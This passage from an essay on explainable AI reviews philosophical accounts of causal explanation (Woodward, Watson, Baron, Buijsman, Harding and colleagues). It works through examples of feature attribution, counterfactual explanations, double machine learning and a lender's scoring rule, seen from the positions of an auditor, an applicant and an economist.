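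Karimi concedes that correlations may be enough for spotting patterns, biases or anomalies, and more generally that how much causal knowledge people need depends on their purpose. This means giving up the idea that every useful explanation requires the true causal model. The remaining claim, which is far easier to defend, is that people's questions about AI are usually causal and that structural causal models are one good way to answer them. Karimi describes the position in much this way in an appendix. If anything, Karimi concedes too much about bias, since whether a lender's program uses race is a causal question about the program. We can answer it by changing the entry for race and running the program again, but not from a correlation between race and refusals.

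### What if things had been different?

The philosopher James Woodward (1997) proposed a less demanding standard, under which an explanation should answer "what if things had been different" questions about the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives a standard example of an explanation that fails. A man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant, but the pills don't explain this, because he wouldn't have become pregnant without them either.

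Woodward's standard doesn't require a complete or exact model. For example, the rule that a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched fails once the spring breaks. The rule still explains the pull of an unbroken spring, because it correctly predicts what would happen over some range of changes.

By this standard, the formula a + b explains why the program predicted 24 cm, but it doesn't explain a plant's height, because it gives the wrong height for a plant with gene B knocked out. Gene A's Shapley value of 2 shows only how far the prediction would fall if gene A were at its baseline.

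Woodward's followers need not hold that every explanation is causal. Some other philosophers do hold this, and try to show that apparent exceptions convey causal information indirectly. Several recent writers reject the claim. Machine learning has plausible examples of non-causal explanation. For instance, an engineer might ask why a linear formula, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c, never learns to compute "exclusive or". Whatever the weights are, its outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as its outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0). For exclusive or, these sums would have to be 0 and 2. This arithmetic fully explains the failure, and no intervention on the training process could prevent it.

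### Demands on explanation methods

Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, uses Woodward's standard to argue that explanations of models are always causal. In his example, a program diagnoses Jack with a rare disease, although he has no symptoms. If lowering only the heart rate in Jack's record removes the diagnosis, his heart rate was causally responsible for the prediction. Watson therefore agrees with much of what Karimi says, but a single comparison like this doesn't need a model of Jack's body.

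Watson wants explanation methods to make clear whether they explain the machine-learning model or the world it describes, such as a patient's disease. Like Chen and colleagues, he recommends marginal measures for explaining the model and conditional ones for explaining the world, but he adds that learning about the disease also requires a structural causal model.

He also complains that most methods don't report how often they are wrong. He borrows the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, which a claim would very probably fail if it were false. Passing such a test is good evidence for the claim. The weight-scrambling test of saliency maps is not severe, since pure noise could pass it.

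Methods such as LIME often don't specify how large an area around the input their straight line is meant to cover, though the size can greatly change the explanation. In the earlier model, gene A's contribution rises to 13 and then declines. For a plant at 12, a line through the points one unit to either side falls from 13 to 11, while a line through the points two units to either side is flat, at 10. Watson suggests reporting how the slope and its uncertainty vary with the size of the area.

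Finally, Watson thinks an explanation should be a dialogue. Jack may want to know what he can do about his condition, while his doctor wants to understand the disease mechanism, and either may have follow-up questions. Few methods allowed such a dialogue when Watson wrote. Chatbots now make it easy, though their explanations still need checking.

### Whether counterfactual explanations give causal understanding

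Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, examines counterfactual explanations, such as those a lender might give to rejected applicants. Under Woodward's definition, an input is a direct cause of the decision if some change to it alone would change the decision. A group of inputs can be a cause in the same way. Baron concludes that these explanations always contain some causal information about the program. This is a weak standard, because an explanation that replaced every entry on a rejected form with the entries from an approved one would also meet it.

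Counterfactual explanations don't guarantee complete information, and Baron shows how a dishonest bank could exploit this. In the example, Alex suspects that a bank refused him a loan because of his race. The bank measures changes so that a different race always counts as a larger change than a different income or level of savings. Its explanations report only the smallest change that would have got him the loan, so they never mention race, even if changing his race alone would have been enough. The explanations are all true, but they give him no grounds to contest the decision.

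Baron's solution is to give applicants a complete list of the decision's causes, which they can use to contest it, and a list of feasible changes that could get them a better decision. The complete list could be very hard to compile. A program with 30 inputs has over a billion possible groups of inputs, and Baron leaves open whether anyone could check them efficiently.

The list would also contain irrelevant inputs. Baron counts an input that isn't a cause on its own as part of a cause if changing it together with others changes the decision, so an input that has no effect on the decision would qualify when paired with income. A better rule would include a combined change only if every part of it is necessary. This would still reveal a bank that requires $70,000 from one race and $50,000 from another. If Alex earns $40,000, changing his race alone makes no difference, but at an income of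 $60,000 it changes the decision.

### From predictions to scientific explanations

Baron is concerned with explaining the program itself, while Buijsman's *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* concludes that machine learning can explain the world if researchers build their models for causal inference.

One such method is double machine learning. Let T be a possible cause, Y the outcome and X the other relevant variables. In the simplest version, the method assumes

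Y = θT + g(X) + noise
T = m(X) + noise

where θ is the effect of T on Y. One model predicts T from X, and another predicts Y from X. The researchers then test whether the errors of the first model help to predict the errors of the second.

Suppose the breeder uses this method on gene B and has measured both gene A and the regulator Z. After the two models account for A and Z, the remaining variation in gene B's activity is unrelated to the remaining variation in height, so the estimated effect is correctly zero. If she hasn't measured Z, its influence remains in both, and the method wrongly estimates that each unit of gene B adds one centimetre. A purpose-built model therefore still relies on causal assumptions about which variables to account for.

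Other methods are designed to learn the causal graph itself, but Buijsman reports that they are unreliable. In one experiment, a method based on neural networks found a true arrow in 54 of 100 runs and drew it backwards in 35. It included one false arrow in 95 of the runs.

An ordinary predictive model can at best suggest explanations to test. Buijsman discusses a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Doctors were sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they got better treatment. Even a perfect description of how the model worked would suggest that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia.

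Buijsman also doubts that a program's inputs can "cause" its outputs, since philosophers usually consider software an abstract object, like a number. If they can't, Karimi's questions about models aren't literally causal. But a program running on a machine is a physical process, and editing a loan application changes what appears on the loan officer's screen. In any case, Buijsman accepts that the output depends on the input in a way that allows the same kind of analysis.

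### Explanation as communication

Even a correct causal explanation can be useless to the person who hears it. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, judge an explanation by how much it helps the listener make decisions. They still require it to mention a real cause, since they take the word "because" to introduce one.

In one of their examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob, whose own roof is thatched, asks why. He considers four possibilities equally likely: the thatch alone mattered, the drought alone mattered, both were necessary, or either was enough. Replacing his roof is worth 0 to him, and keeping it is worth 1 if thatch doesn't cause fires and −1 if it does. The expected value of keeping it is therefore (−1 + 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = −½.

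In fact, both the thatch and the drought were necessary. If his neighbour Alice says "because the roof was thatched", Bob can rule out the possibility that only the drought mattered, and the expected value of keeping his roof falls to −1. If she says "because there was a drought", he can rule out the possibility that only the thatch mattered, and the value rises to −⅓. Both statements are true and each eliminates one possibility, but only the first makes the right choice clearer. Harding and colleagues assume that people choose the better option more reliably when the options differ more in value.

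This approach helps with an old puzzle about a fatal carriage accident. A physician would attribute the death to bleeding, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake, and a town planner to tall shrubs at the bend. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen concluded that what counts as explanatory depends on the context. Harding and colleagues reply that each of the four names a part of the same causal story, and that which part is useful depends on what the listener needs.

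Their account allows for Karimi's causal model without requiring anyone to state it in full. But it assumes that the speaker knows the true causes and wants to help. Alex's bank knows how its program works, but it has a reason to mention only his income.

### One refusal, three readers

Suppose a lender's program computes a score as income minus debt, in thousands of dollars, plus 10 if the applicant lives in a richer district. It approves applicants who score 60 or more. An applicant from a poorer district earns $58,000 and owes $6,000, so her score is 52 and the program rejects her.

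An auditor who wants to know whether the program treats people differently because of where they live doesn't need a causal model of the applicant's life. Feature attribution and one experiment on the program are enough. A typical successful applicant earns $62,000, owes $4,000 and lives in a richer district, for a score of 68. With that person as the baseline, Shapley values divide the rejected applicant's difference of −16 into −4 for income, −2 for debt and −10 for the district. When the auditor changes only the district on the form, the program approves the loan. To find out whether the rule disadvantages a particular racial group, the auditor also needs to know who lives where, but a correlation between race and district is enough for that.

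The applicant wants to know what to do. The attribution suggests moving, but if she would have to borrow $5,000 to move, her score would be 58 − 11 + 10 = 57, and the program would reject her again. A raise of $2,000 would be enough if she also paid off her debt. She needs to know the lender's rule and how each step would affect her own finances, but not why other people default. The effects on her finances form a small causal model, which she may know better than the lender does.

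An economist wants to know whether living in a poorer district makes people less likely to repay. She can't learn this from the lender's program, however well anyone explains it. People with insecure jobs may both live in cheaper districts and miss more payments, which would make the district like gene B. The economist could measure job security and adjust for it, assuming no other important confounder is missing. Or, if a city offered homes in richer districts by lottery, she could compare how often winners and losers defaulted, without a full causal model of either group. If the rates were equal, moving had no effect on repayment, although the lender's program might still predict defaults better with the district than without it.
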